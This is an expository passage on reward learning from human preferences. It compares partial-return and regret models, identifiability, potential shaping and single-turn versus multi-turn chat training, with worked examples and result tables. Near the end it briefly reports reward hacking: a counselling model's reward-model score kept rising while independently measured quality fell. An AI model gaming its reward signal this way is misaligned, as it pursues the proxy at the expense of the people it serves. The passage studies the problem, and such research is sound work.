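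Evidence against partial return also comes from a separate team with a different explanation. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, questioned two assumptions behind the sum of rewards. One is that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, which researchers call a *Markovian* reward. The other is that every step counts equally. A person watches a clip from beginning to end, so early events can colour the judgement of later ones, and a striking moment may outweigh everything else. Their preference model therefore scores a segment as

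score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the number of steps. Each reward r may depend on everything in the segment up to that step, and each weight w on the whole segment. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learns both from the comparisons. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average. The usual logistic formula then turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

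The researchers themselves compared simulated robots' behaviour, giving 100 to 1,000 answers per task. They fitted three kinds of reward to the same answers and trained policies on those rewards. The table shows average scores, with results for the benchmark's own reward as a reference.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markovian reward, equal weights | Reward with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
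|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The gain was large in the mazes and small for the robot arm. Memory alone helped little in the mazes, where the older network with memory scored only 24. The weights peaked at moments a person would probably notice, such as a turn toward the goal or the robot flipping over. With 300 answers, the team taught a one-legged robot to do double backflips. A Markovian reward failed at this, apparently because the reward has to track how many times the robot has already flipped.

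Another result from Kim and colleagues is more relevant to how people judge. Their own answers often differed from those of a program that always picked the segment with the higher total reward. In one maze example, the human rater took the robot's direction into account and the program did not. The program's error is the same kind that partial return makes with the two walkers in the corridor. The raters were experts who knew the purpose of the work, so their answers may not be typical, but they had not been taught the delivery game or its prices.

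A rater who cares about direction of travel may be judging regret, or may be reacting to the history of the clip in a way that no fixed reward per step can express. The delivery study could test regret strictly because the true reward determined every prediction except for one scaling factor. Preference Transformer learns its rewards and weights freely from the answers, so it can fit many patterns of judgement without predicting any of them in advance. Kim and colleagues suggested combining their model with regret but did not compare the two. Knox and colleagues have released their human comparisons, so the two models could be compared on the same answers.

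## Rewards that fit every comparison and still give the wrong behaviour

Even unlimited answers from perfectly consistent raters can leave the goal undetermined, because reward functions that lead to opposite behaviour sometimes give the same answer to every comparison. More data therefore can't always fix a bad learned reward, although both preference models produced good drivers on the delivery map once they had enough answers.

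Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since changes such as doubling every reward leave the best policies the same. Knox and colleagues therefore define identifiability in terms of policies. Suppose a preference model uses a true reward to generate infinitely many preferences for every possible pair of segments of some fixed length. The preference model is *identifiable* if every reward function that fits those preferences as well as possible has the same best policies as the true reward. This must hold in every task and for every segment length, so a single counterexample shows that a model is not identifiable. The learner must also recover a suitable discount factor.

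Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) generalise the idea in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Data are good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit them give the same result for that purpose.

### A gamble with the wrong prize

A player chooses between a safe option that pays 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble pays 0.5 on average, so the best policy takes it. If each segment shows one choice and its result, raters see only a win, a loss or the safe option. Raters who always pick the higher partial return prefer the win to the safe option and the safe option to the loss.

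If the algorithm learns a prize of 9 instead of 11, every comparison comes out as before, but the gamble is now worth −0.5 on average, so the best policy refuses it. Any positive prize would fit the comparisons equally well, because the order of the three results doesn't show whether the prize makes up for the loss.

Comparisons based on regret do distinguish the two prizes. With a prize of 11, gambling is the right decision, so it has a regret of 0 whether it wins or loses, and the safe option has a regret of 0.5. With a prize of 9, the safe option has a regret of 0 and the gamble has a regret of 0.5, whatever its result. Raters therefore prefer the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, as they should.

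This only works if raters ignore luck completely, rating a lost gamble as highly as a won one. Raters who judge by the change in expected return score the win, the safe option and the loss at 10.5, −0.5 and −10.5 with the larger prize, and at 9, 0 and −10 with the smaller one. The order is the same for both prizes, so even consistent answers don't determine the best choice, as with partial return.

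A similar failure can occur even when nothing is random. Suppose one way out of a room takes a single step with a penalty of 10, and another takes two steps with a penalty of 4 each, so the longer way is better, with a total of 8. Comparing one-step segments shows only that a penalty of 4 is better than a penalty of 10. A model that learns a penalty of 6 instead of 4 also fits those comparisons, but it raises the total for the longer way to 12, so the agent takes the one-step exit. Comparing two-step segments would settle this case, but Knox and colleagues show how to build, for any fixed segment length, a longer chain that causes the same failure.

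### A constant that reverses the task

In the corridor, each step has a reward of −1. Adding 2 to every reward turns this into +1, and each walker's partial return changes from −2 to +2. Without discounting, adding a constant c to every reward raises the partial return of any n-step segment by c × n. When both segments have the same length, the difference between their partial returns stays the same, and so does the probability of every answer.

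But the best policy changes. At +1 per step, a walker who reaches the goal stops collecting reward, so the best policy is to walk about forever without reaching it. The constant would be harmless if every run lasted the same number of steps, because all policies would then gain the same amount. Knox and colleagues suspect this is one reason researchers often force tasks to have a fixed length. Other researchers normalise the learned reward or penalise large values, which also picks out one constant. But that constant comes from the method rather than from the raters, and the papers that use these methods don't discuss what it implies about the goal.

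One way to learn the constant from raters is to fix the reward after the end of the task at zero and include segments that end early. If one walker reaches the goal on the first of two steps and another keeps walking, the partial returns are −1 and −2 under the true reward but +1 and +2 under the shifted one, so the two rewards rank the walkers in opposite order. The second round of delivery comparisons used this method. It assumes that raters place no value on the time after the task ends, which may be wrong if a van that finishes early can take another order.

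This failure depends on the segments being the same length. Skalse and colleagues prove that if raters compare segments of every length, including empty ones, and their answers follow the logistic formula, an unlimited number of answers determines the reward of every transition that can occur.

Comparisons based on partial return can also fail to reveal the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 3 now and finish, or take nothing now and 4 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 3.6, so the agent should wait. With a factor of 0.5, waiting is worth 2, so the agent should take the 3. If each segment is one step long, its partial return is its immediate reward, which is 3, 0 or 4 whatever the discount factor, so no number of comparisons can reveal which factor the rater had in mind. Regret does reveal it, because taking the 3 has a regret of 0.6 with a factor of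 0.9 and 0 with a factor of 0.5.

Segments for language models are usually one step long. The discount factor has no effect when a single response is the whole task, but it matters when a developer uses the same reward over a conversation of several turns. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner already knows the discount factor.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

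Raters who make mistakes can provide more information than raters who don't. Under the logistic formula, the frequency of mistakes depends on how far apart two partial returns are, so it shows the size of the difference as well as its direction. Raters would choose the safe option over the win about 17 times in a million if the prize were 11, and about 123 times in a million if it were 9. Unlimited noisy answers are therefore enough to determine the right choice in the gamble, and the right exit if the time after the end counts as zero. They can't determine the constant when all segments have the same length, or the discount factor when all segments are one step long, because different values then produce the same answer frequencies.

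In practice, this information is hard to obtain. Even 100,000 answers to the same pair would contain only about 2 mistakes with the larger prize and 12 with the smaller one. Skalse and colleagues stress that the result also depends on the exact shape of the noise. Many other patterns of human error would not reveal sizes in this way. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on one kind of error an undesirable crutch.

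Asking raters about the odds themselves is more direct. A rater who compares an even chance of 11 or −10 with a certain 0 should accept the gamble, but should refuse it if the prize is 9, so one consistent answer is enough to tell the two cases apart. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between probability distributions over complete runs determine the reward closely enough to identify the best policies in that environment. The idea goes back to the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices between lotteries to measure utility. The regret model gets a similar benefit from ordinary clips because it scores a gamble by its average result rather than the result shown.

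Knox and colleagues tested the problem on small grids with a safe exit that gave a reward of 50 and risky exits that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. They used ten grids for each pair of risky rewards and 3,000 comparisons per grid. For each preference model, a program answered the comparisons using that model's formula, and the model learned from those answers. The table shows how many of the ten grids ended with a near-optimal policy.

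| Possible payments at a risky exit | Average | Partial return, consistent answers | Partial return, noisy answers | Regret, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With noise, partial return gave the right behaviour in the last row but not in the second. A likely reason is that a reward of 1,000 beats the safe exit by 950, and with a gap that large the formula produces almost no mistakes to learn from. In the third row, the safe and risky exits are worth almost the same, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

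### Why regret determines the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. The proof requires only that raters choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. So it doesn't depend on the logistic formula, and it also covers raters who never make mistakes.

1. The true reward predicts the frequency of every answer exactly, and no reward function can have a lower loss. A learned reward that fits equally well must therefore predict the same frequencies.
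2. If raters choose one segment more than half the time, it has less regret. The learned reward and the true reward must therefore put all segments in the same order of regret.
3. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the segment is a best action. Such segments always exist, since an agent can act as well as possible from any state. They come first in the order under both rewards.
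4. Every best action appears in one of these top segments, because an agent can take it and then continue with other best actions. No other action appears in them. The two rewards therefore agree on which actions are best in each state.
5. A policy is one of the best exactly when it takes only best actions. The two rewards therefore have the same best policies.

Partial return fails at the third step because no fixed value of it indicates good behaviour. A segment may have the highest partial return because of luck, or because it shows one low-penalty step on a route whose total penalty is high.

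The proof uses only the highest-ranked policies, and the definition requires nothing more. Two reward functions can share the same best policies and still disagree about the second-best ones. In the example from Gleave and colleagues, if the route to the user's favourite place closes after deployment, the user could still end up at the worst place.

### What regret leaves undetermined

Regret determines the best policies but not the reward. We can compare the corridor's true reward with two alternatives. The first gives +1 for every step. The second gives −2 for a step toward the goal and 0 for a step away, except that hitting the wall gives −1. Walker A again goes from cell 4 to cell 2, and Walker B goes from cell 2 to cell 4.

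| Reward for a step toward the goal / away | Partial return of A and B | Regret of A and B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 / −1 (true) | −2, −2 | 0, 4 | Go to the goal |
| +1 / +1 | +2, +2 | 0, 0 | Never reach the goal |
| −2 / 0 | −4, 0 | 0, 4 | Go to the goal |

Under the reward in the last row, the direct route to the goal still earns the highest total, even though the reward looks perverse, because anything gained by moving away from the goal is lost on the way back. Researchers call this kind of change *potential shaping*. It adds a number for the state where a step ends and subtracts the number for the state where it began. Here the number is the distance from the goal. The additions cancel along the way, so the best policies stay the same. Partial return distinguishes the true reward from this harmless alternative but not from the disastrous one in the row above, whereas regret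 distinguishes it from the disastrous one but not from the harmless one.

In their 2026 work on language models, Kim and colleagues prove a related result for training that penalises departures from the original model. The best policy in that setting is a precise set of probabilities, and the reward functions that share it differ only by shaping of this kind. Each step has the same regret under all of them. An algorithm that maximises reward has to use one of these functions, and with limited data the choice can affect what the agent learns.

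The ambiguity becomes harmful if the environment changes. In the earlier gamble with payments of 11 and −10, the learned reward might swap the two, giving −10 for the win and 11 for the loss. The average is still 0.5, so every decision has the same regret as under the correct reward, and no comparison of regret can reveal the error. If the odds then improve so that the player wins nine times out of ten, the gamble is truly worth 8.9 on average, but its average under the learned reward is −7.9, so the agent refuses it.

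Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for any data that depend only on the expected total reward of each action, including comparisons of regret. If the probabilities of an action's results change after training, a reward function that fits the training data perfectly can give that action any average reward. The theorem requires that the reward can depend on an action's result, as in a gamble. Partial return can do better here, because raters who judge results would notice at once that the learned reward function gives losing a higher reward than winning.

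### How far the proof reaches in practice

The other assumptions are just as demanding. The proof requires every possible pair of segments to appear in the data infinitely often, while the human study covered about 0.004% of the pairs on its map. Real datasets never contain every pair, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the learned reward as only partially identified and limited by which comparisons the data contain. The proof also assumes exact regrets and a search over all reward functions, while the algorithm in the delivery study estimated regret from 70 stored policies.

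The theorem also requires raters to follow the regret model exactly. The weights fitted to the delivery answers suggest that people give the start of a segment only about half the weight that the model does. In the corridor, a step from cell 1 to the goal and a step from cell 4 to cell 3 both have zero regret, so the regret model predicts an even split. The fitted weights predict that about 60% of raters would pick the step to the goal. The third step of the proof requires the two to tie for the top of the order, and they would no longer do so. The learned policy could still be good, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

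A gentler test uses finite data from ideal raters. Knox and colleagues ran it on 100 random delivery maps, varying the size of the grid, the rewards, and the number of good, bad and fatal cells. Each segment began in a random cell and continued with three random moves. The regret model did better with both 30 and 3,000 comparisons. The table shows the number of maps on which each model reached a near-optimal policy when it learned from its own kind of answers.

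| Comparisons | Both models | Only regret | Only partial return | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 10 | 39 |
| 10 | 40 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| 30 | 66 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 300 | 83 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 87 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 88 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The regret model's advantage in average score was statistically significant for both noisy and consistent answers, except with three comparisons. But partial return succeeded on 91 maps with the largest dataset, so a preference model that fails in theory can still work well on most tasks of a given kind. The experiment also favoured partial return, because no move had a random result and the data included segments that ended early, which gave the algorithm information about the constant. When the experiment was repeated without those segments, partial return did worse and regret was unaffected.

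On 30 maps with consistent answers, partial return performed much better as segments grew from one step to twenty, while regret showed no clear trend. At twenty steps, the two performed about equally well, and partial return was sometimes slightly ahead. Longer segments probably help partial return because they show more of the consequences that short clips cut off. The case for regret is therefore strongest for short clips, which are also the easiest for people to compare.

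### When one model has to serve many prompts

The identifiability theorem also assumes that a policy can take the best action in every state. A language model with limited capacity can't always do this, and improving its response to one prompt may worsen its response to another. The developer then needs to know how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, a gain of 100, and another slightly improves the style of the other two responses, a gain of 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, so counting wins favours it. They prove that no algorithm that learns only from which response is better can always find the most preferred model.

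Zhao, Dai and Awasthi reach a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025), even when the algorithm can request unlimited, error-free comparisons as it learns. They treat a language model as a set of strategies acquired in pretraining, and further training as learning which strategy to use for each prompt. In their simplest case, the model can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The following numbers fit their construction.

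| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C is not the best on any prompt, but it has the highest total. If it were worth only 0.1 on each prompt, it would have the lowest total and A would be the right choice, yet the raters' rankings on each prompt would stay the same. Standard RLHF picks A in both cases because here it works like an election in which a strategy gets 2 points for each prompt where it ranks first and 1 for each where it ranks second. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2.

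Zhao and colleagues show that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some goal for which the result falls short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. This worst case doesn't predict the loss for an ordinary chatbot, but it may matter for reasoning, where going back to check one's work is slightly annoying on easy problems and very valuable on hard ones. Raters who compare one answer at a time would then favour the more direct strategy too often.

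Noisy answers don't necessarily reveal how strongly people prefer one response to another. Zhao and colleagues report that the impossibility remains under a version of the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores. If a response's strength in that model is its utility, responses worth 1 and 2 on one prompt produce the same choice frequencies as responses worth 100 and 200 on another. Whitfill and Slocum also object to the usual logistic version. Nearly everyone will reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice in favour of one without it, so the choice frequencies in the two cases are almost the same. Most datasets also contain each pair only once, so they don't provide choice frequencies.

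Using regret doesn't solve this problem when raters compare two complete responses to the same prompt, because regret and partial return give the same preferences between complete runs from a common start. For regret to help, raters would have to compare a mistake on one prompt with a mistake on another, and standard datasets don't include such comparisons.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. If the amounts measure utility correctly and cover every prompt and response, they are enough to find the best model. Labelling took about 6% to 10% longer than simple comparisons. On new examples, a model trained on the amounts had about 56% lower prediction error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the test was to predict stated amounts and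 only the first model was trained on them. The payments were also hypothetical, and the method assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

### Other explanations for the same answers

Even with unlimited data on a single prompt, raters' choices can reflect more than reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models raters who don't examine every difference between responses and who have a default choice, such as the response on the left. In this model, the log-odds of choosing a response equal the rater's attention times the difference in reward, plus the pull of the default. If 88% of raters choose the first response, the log-odds are about 2. That could mean a reward difference of 2 with full attention, or 4 with half the attention. With full attention, the first response could also be worse by 1 but gain 3 from being the default. More choices of the same kind would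 make the 88% estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Raters may also have several goals at once. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that a rater could not compare. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) instead treats "incomparable" as an answer that can reveal a conflict between goals. In its model, a clear preference becomes more likely as the total difference across all goals grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences on the separate goals diverge.

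With one goal, this adds no ambiguity. With two, unlimited and sufficiently varied answers determine the goals, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of goals fit the same answers. Suppose one route beats another by 2 on speed and loses by 1 on both safety and comfort. The total difference is 0 and the spread is about 1.41. A route that gains 1.73 on speed, loses 1.73 on safety and ties on comfort has the same total and spread, so the model predicts the same answers for both. The answers still determine the total over all goals, which is enough for a developer who wants to weigh the goals equally, but not for one who later wants to give safety more weight.

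A similar problem arises when a reward model also represents uncertainty about how good a response is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes each response by an average reward and a spread around it. Comparisons can't determine the zero point or the scale, because adding a constant to every average, or multiplying all averages and spreads by the same number, doesn't change the predicted preferences. Two extra labels per response, which record whether it clears a lower and a higher threshold, are enough to fix both. Like the zero reward after the end of a task, these labels supply information that comparisons can't.

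## When judgements of regret are read as rewards

Most developers fit reward models with the partial return formula, but the delivery study suggests that people judge by something closer to regret. If so, these developers are misinterpreting nearly every answer they train on, and it is surprising that the method works as well as it does. To explain this, Knox and colleagues argue in a 2023 paper that the algorithm learns the optimal advantage, which the developer then mistakes for a reward.

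Both preference models add up one number per step and use the same logistic formula, so we can call that number g and leave its meaning open. The g that best fits the raters' answers is a reward function if they add up rewards, and the optimal advantage if they judge by regret. The fitting program runs the same way in both cases, since it receives only segments and answers.

After learning g, a developer who interprets it as a reward uses reinforcement learning to find the policy that collects the most of it, but one who interprets it as an advantage can skip that stage and choose the action with the highest g in each state, which researchers call acting *greedily*. This also avoids estimating state values repeatedly, which slowed the 2022 method.

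### Why exact advantages work as rewards

In the corridor, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away, or −1 if the walker hits the wall. Suppose a developer uses these numbers as rewards. A walker who goes straight to the goal collects 0, which is the highest possible total because no step scores above 0. A wrong step lowers the total permanently, so the best policy is still to go straight to the goal.

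Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in every task.

1. No action has an optimal advantage above 0, so no policy can collect a total above 0.
2. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of exactly 0, so a policy that always takes such actions collects exactly 0. Under the new reward, every state value is therefore 0.
3. The total for an action is its own score plus the value of the next state, which is 0. The best action is the one with the highest score, and that is the same action as before.

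The discount factor also no longer affects what the agent chooses, because a future worth 0 is still worth 0 after discounting. In the earlier choice between 3 now and 4 on the next step, a rater with a discount factor of 0.9 gives taking the 3 an advantage of −0.6 and waiting an advantage of 0. An agent trained with these advantages as rewards waits, even if the developer sets its discount factor to 0.5. With the original rewards and a factor of 0.5, it would take the 3.

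Exact advantages can even speed up learning, because they are a case of potential shaping. The odd-looking reward in the previous section added the distance from the goal, which is the state value with its sign reversed. Adding the state value itself has the opposite effect:

shaped reward = reward + value of the end state − value of the start state.

For a step from cell 3 toward the goal, this gives −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, and for a step away, −1 − 4 + 3 = −2. These are the optimal advantages. Knox and colleagues point out that Ng, Harada and Russell singled out this choice in their 1999 work on reward shaping because it leaves so little to learn. The shaped reward is immediately lower for a wrong step than for the right one, whereas the original reward is −1 for every step, so the walker has to discover over many attempts that some routes are shorter.

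The team tested this on 100 random delivery grids with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error how much total reward to expect from each action. It learned fastest from the exact advantages, more slowly from advantages fitted to 100,000 comparisons, and slowest from the true reward. Acting greedily on the fitted advantages did better than all three over the course of training because it needed no trials. A developer who mistakes the advantage for a reward therefore runs an unnecessary stage of training, but may still get a good policy from it.

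### A tenth of a point per lap

The proof requires the best action in each state to have an advantage of exactly 0, but fitted advantages have errors. Comparing segments of equal length can't show whether this holds, because adding the same constant to every step's advantage doesn't change any of the comparisons.

If the fitted scores in the corridor have the right differences but are all 1.05 too high, a step toward the goal scores +1.05 and a step away scores −0.95. A lap from cell 3 to cell 4 and back then scores +0.1. Going straight to the goal from cell 3 scores 3.15, but doing a hundred laps first scores 13.15, and the total grows without limit as laps are added. Reinforcement learning, if it successfully maximizes the total score, therefore finds a policy that never reaches the goal.

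If the scores are only 0.95 too high, the same lap scores −0.1, so the policy goes to the goal instead of walking about. A greedy walker goes to the goal in both cases, because the step toward it always scores 2 more than the step away.

Here the negative lap happens to produce the right behaviour, but elsewhere it can be disastrous. Suppose a robot should patrol two rooms forever, next to a staircase. Each patrol step has a reward of 0, while falling down the stairs has a reward of −20 and ends the task. The exact advantages are also 0 and −20. If every fitted score is 0.05 too low, a lap of two steps scores −0.1 and the fall scores −20.05. After 201 laps the robot's total is −20.1, already worse than the fall, and it keeps dropping. Without discounting, the policy with the highest total therefore sends the robot down the stairs at once, and would do so even if the reward for falling were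 −2,000. A robot that greedily picks the highest-scoring action at each step would keep patrolling, since −0.05 is higher than −20.05.

An agent avoids the end of a task if the total reward around the best loop is positive, and seeks it if that total is negative. Knox and colleagues used this to predict when treating the fitted advantage as a reward would do better or worse than acting on it greedily.

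| Highest total for any loop | Ending the task is truly best | Going on forever is truly best |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 (agent never ends the task) | Greedy choice does as well or better | Use as a reward does as well or better |
| Below 0 (agent always ends the task) | Use as a reward does as well or better | Greedy choice does as well or better |

(The paper's own table names the winners the other way round. That contradicts the reasoning printed beside it and looks like a labelling slip.)

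The researchers compared the two methods in 1,080 runs on 90 very small grids. Each run used 10, 100 or 1,000 comparisons between segments of one or two steps, and a program that judged by regret gave either consistent or noisy answers. On a third of the grids, the best policy was to go on forever. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, 73 of them in the direction they had predicted. In the other two, both policies were nearly optimal and the difference was small.

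So the mistake made no difference in 93% of the runs. We shouldn't rely much on that figure outside this experiment, because the grids were at most five cells by two. The 73 out of 75 result is also less independent than it sounds, because the team formed the hypothesis while analysing 90 small grids and apparently tested it on the same ones. Still, the argument about loops is simple enough to need little confirmation. A developer would most want to know which sign the best loop will have, but Knox and colleagues say they have not worked out what determines it.

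### Adding time after the end

One repair is to subtract the best score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action scores 0 everywhere, as the proof requires. On 90 small grids this removed every difference between the two methods. The team still advises against it. A developer who is sure that raters judge by regret can act greedily and doesn't need the repair. If the raters judged by partial return, the repair could remove the incentive to reach the goal. In the corridor, the fitted function would be −1 for every step, and the repair would turn every −1 into 0, leaving the walker no reason to go anywhere.

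They prefer to fix this by changing the data, letting a segment continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each step of waiting. The same method reveals the constant under partial return, and it also works when raters judge by regret. Suppose one walker steps from cell 1 to the goal and then waits for a step, while another walks from cell 3 to cell 1. Neither has made a mistake, so raters who judge by regret split evenly. If every score is 1.05 too high, the first walker has a total of 1.05 and the second has 2.10, and the formula predicts that 74% of raters will prefer the second. The formula predicts an even split only if the error is 0.

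On 30 random grids, the fitted advantage performed poorly as a reward when the data left out segments that ended early. It performed much better when they were included, while picking the highest-scoring action in each state worked about equally well with or without them. Including them also moved the best score in each state closer to 0, and more data moved it closer still, but it didn't reach 0. The total score around some loops can therefore still have the wrong sign.

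Knox and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion in the version published in 2024 than in the first. They write that where tasks can end at different times, the mistaken reading works only with this addition to the data, which few researchers make. Even then, the remaining errors can push an agent toward or away from ending the task for reasons unrelated to what people want.

### One reply at a time

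Chat models avoid this danger because their developers rarely add up the scores over a conversation. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2, raters compared single replies that continued the same conversation. Training then pushed the model toward replies with a high score and ignored anything that came after them, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

(The algorithm may still treat the words of one reply as a sequence of small decisions, with the reward arriving at the last word. This is only a way of producing a single reply. It doesn't take the user's next message into account.)

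Knox and colleagues object that nobody has explained this choice. A conversation has many turns, and rewards in a multi-step task are supposed to be summed across the steps. Ignoring the later turns can change which reply is best under partial return, but not under regret, because an advantage already accounts for future reward.

Suppose a user asks for flight times to San José without saying whether they mean the city in California or the one in Costa Rica. A correct answer is worth 10. The model can guess, with a 60% chance of being right, after which the user leaves. Or it can ask which city the user means, which subtracts 1 for the user's time and trouble and leads to a correct answer on the next turn.

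| Reply | Expected reward now | Value of what follows | Total | Optimal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the city | 6 | 0 | 6 | −3 |
| Asks which city | −1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

Raters who judge by partial return almost always prefer the guess, so the fitted function gives it the higher score. If a developer used that function as a reward over the whole conversation, the model would still ask, because asking totals 9 and guessing totals 6. If the developer counted only the reward for the next reply, the model would guess. Raters who judge by regret prefer the question about 95% of the time, and a model that picks the reply with the highest score under the function fitted to their judgements asks, as it should.

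In the short talk *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, Knox (2023) hypothesized that chat models turned out so well because raters judge by regret and engineers apply the regret model without knowing it.

The success of these models can't confirm the hypothesis, though. For any set of answers to single replies, both readings involve fitting the same function with the same loss, then choosing the reply with the highest score. They produce the same model and differ only in what its scores mean. If raters like the result, that shows the model learned what raters like in a single reply, but not whether they took the rest of the conversation into account.

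The delivery study helps a little here. Its participants gave too little weight to where a route began, but that matters less when comparing two replies to the same message, because both have the same starting point. The comparison depends on where each reply leads, and participants gave nearly full weight to where a route led. However, they had a map and the van went where they steered it, whereas a person who rates chat replies has to imagine what a stranger will type next.

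### Do raters look past the next reply?

There is some reason to doubt this, partly from Knox's later work. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that language models seldom ask for clarification because raters see only one reply at a time, so a complete answer that assumes too much may look better than a question. They proposed letting each rater answer the model's question, read its next reply, and only then judge. This is close to asking for the judgement in the table's third column instead of the one in its first.

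Their experiments used simulated users who asked factual questions, many of them ambiguous. They trained models to ask a clarifying question every time and compared two ways of ranking the candidate questions. The first used an existing reward model fitted to more than 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. The second checked whether the answer after the clarification matched what each simulated user wanted. The table shows the F1 score, which measures how well the final answers match the expected ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

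| Base model | Before preference training | Ranked by single-reply reward model | Ranked by the later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

If single-reply scores were good estimates of the optimal advantage, they should have identified the questions that led to good answers, but they helped with one base model and made little difference to the other two. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second method used the correct answers for this kind of task while the reward model was general-purpose. It also doesn't directly test human foresight. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary preference data already accounts for how the conversation will go.

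In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view from work on document writing, coding and mathematics. They argue that a conversation can go badly even if each reply scores well. For example, a model can write a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't belong in the same article. To score a candidate reply, they continued the conversation for a few turns, with a second language model playing the user, and scored the result, rather than relying on a rater to look ahead. On document editing, models trained this way did better than those trained on the immediate helpfulness of each reply. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the new method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The score for immediate helpfulness came from a language model, so this is again only indirect evidence about people.

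*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) also found that feedback on whole conversations worked better than feedback on single turns. It suggests that one likely reason is the difficulty of capturing how a single decision affects a whole conversation. Its preferences, too, came from a language model. If a large model has trouble predicting where a reply will lead, a hurried rater may as well, but the regret interpretation of chat training assumes that raters can predict this fairly well.

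### Training over several turns

The mathematics behind the regret interpretation has held up better than its assumption about raters. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) prove that training on one reply at a time improves the whole conversation, provided each reply's score is the total reward expected after it. Subtracting the state value would turn that score into an advantage without changing which reply scores highest. Whether single-reply training is short-sighted therefore depends on what the score includes.

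They tested this on six negotiation games between two language models. After each round of 400 conversations, they fitted a function that predicts the final result from the conversation so far and the next reply. They then trained on single replies with that function as the reward. A comparison method treated each turn as a separate task, with a discount factor of 0. The table shows average discounted return on new scenarios.

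| Game | Before training | Each turn on its own | Future included in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Negotiating a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Negotiating a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

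Looking ahead clearly helped in some games and hardly mattered in others. The scores came from game outcomes, not from anyone's preferences. The experiment therefore shows how useful a score that accounts for the future is, but it doesn't show that human comparisons provide such a score.

It is also unclear which continuation of the conversation a rater should assume. The function in these experiments predicts what the current model will achieve, whereas the optimal advantage assumes the best possible continuation. A rater who judges by regret might reward a clarifying question even though the model would fail to use the user's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that training the model on their labels, which follow its actual next reply, led it to skip some questions whose answers it couldn't use.

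Multi-turn training can test whether a reward model's scores are better read as rewards or as advantages. The test uses a reward model fitted to comparisons of single replies to train two policies, one on the scores of single replies and the other on the total score over a conversation. If the scores are rewards, the second policy should be better, because it can accept a slightly lower score on one reply to gain more on later ones. If the scores are exact advantages, the two policies should do equally well.

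An experiment by Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, reported in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (October 2026), comes close to this. They note that developers still typically train on one reply at a time. The researchers trained a model for counselling conversations with a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. In one run the model wrote a single reply, and in another it wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received their average score. The results were similar, with an outside benchmark of counselling quality rising at first and then falling in both runs while the reward model's score kept rising.

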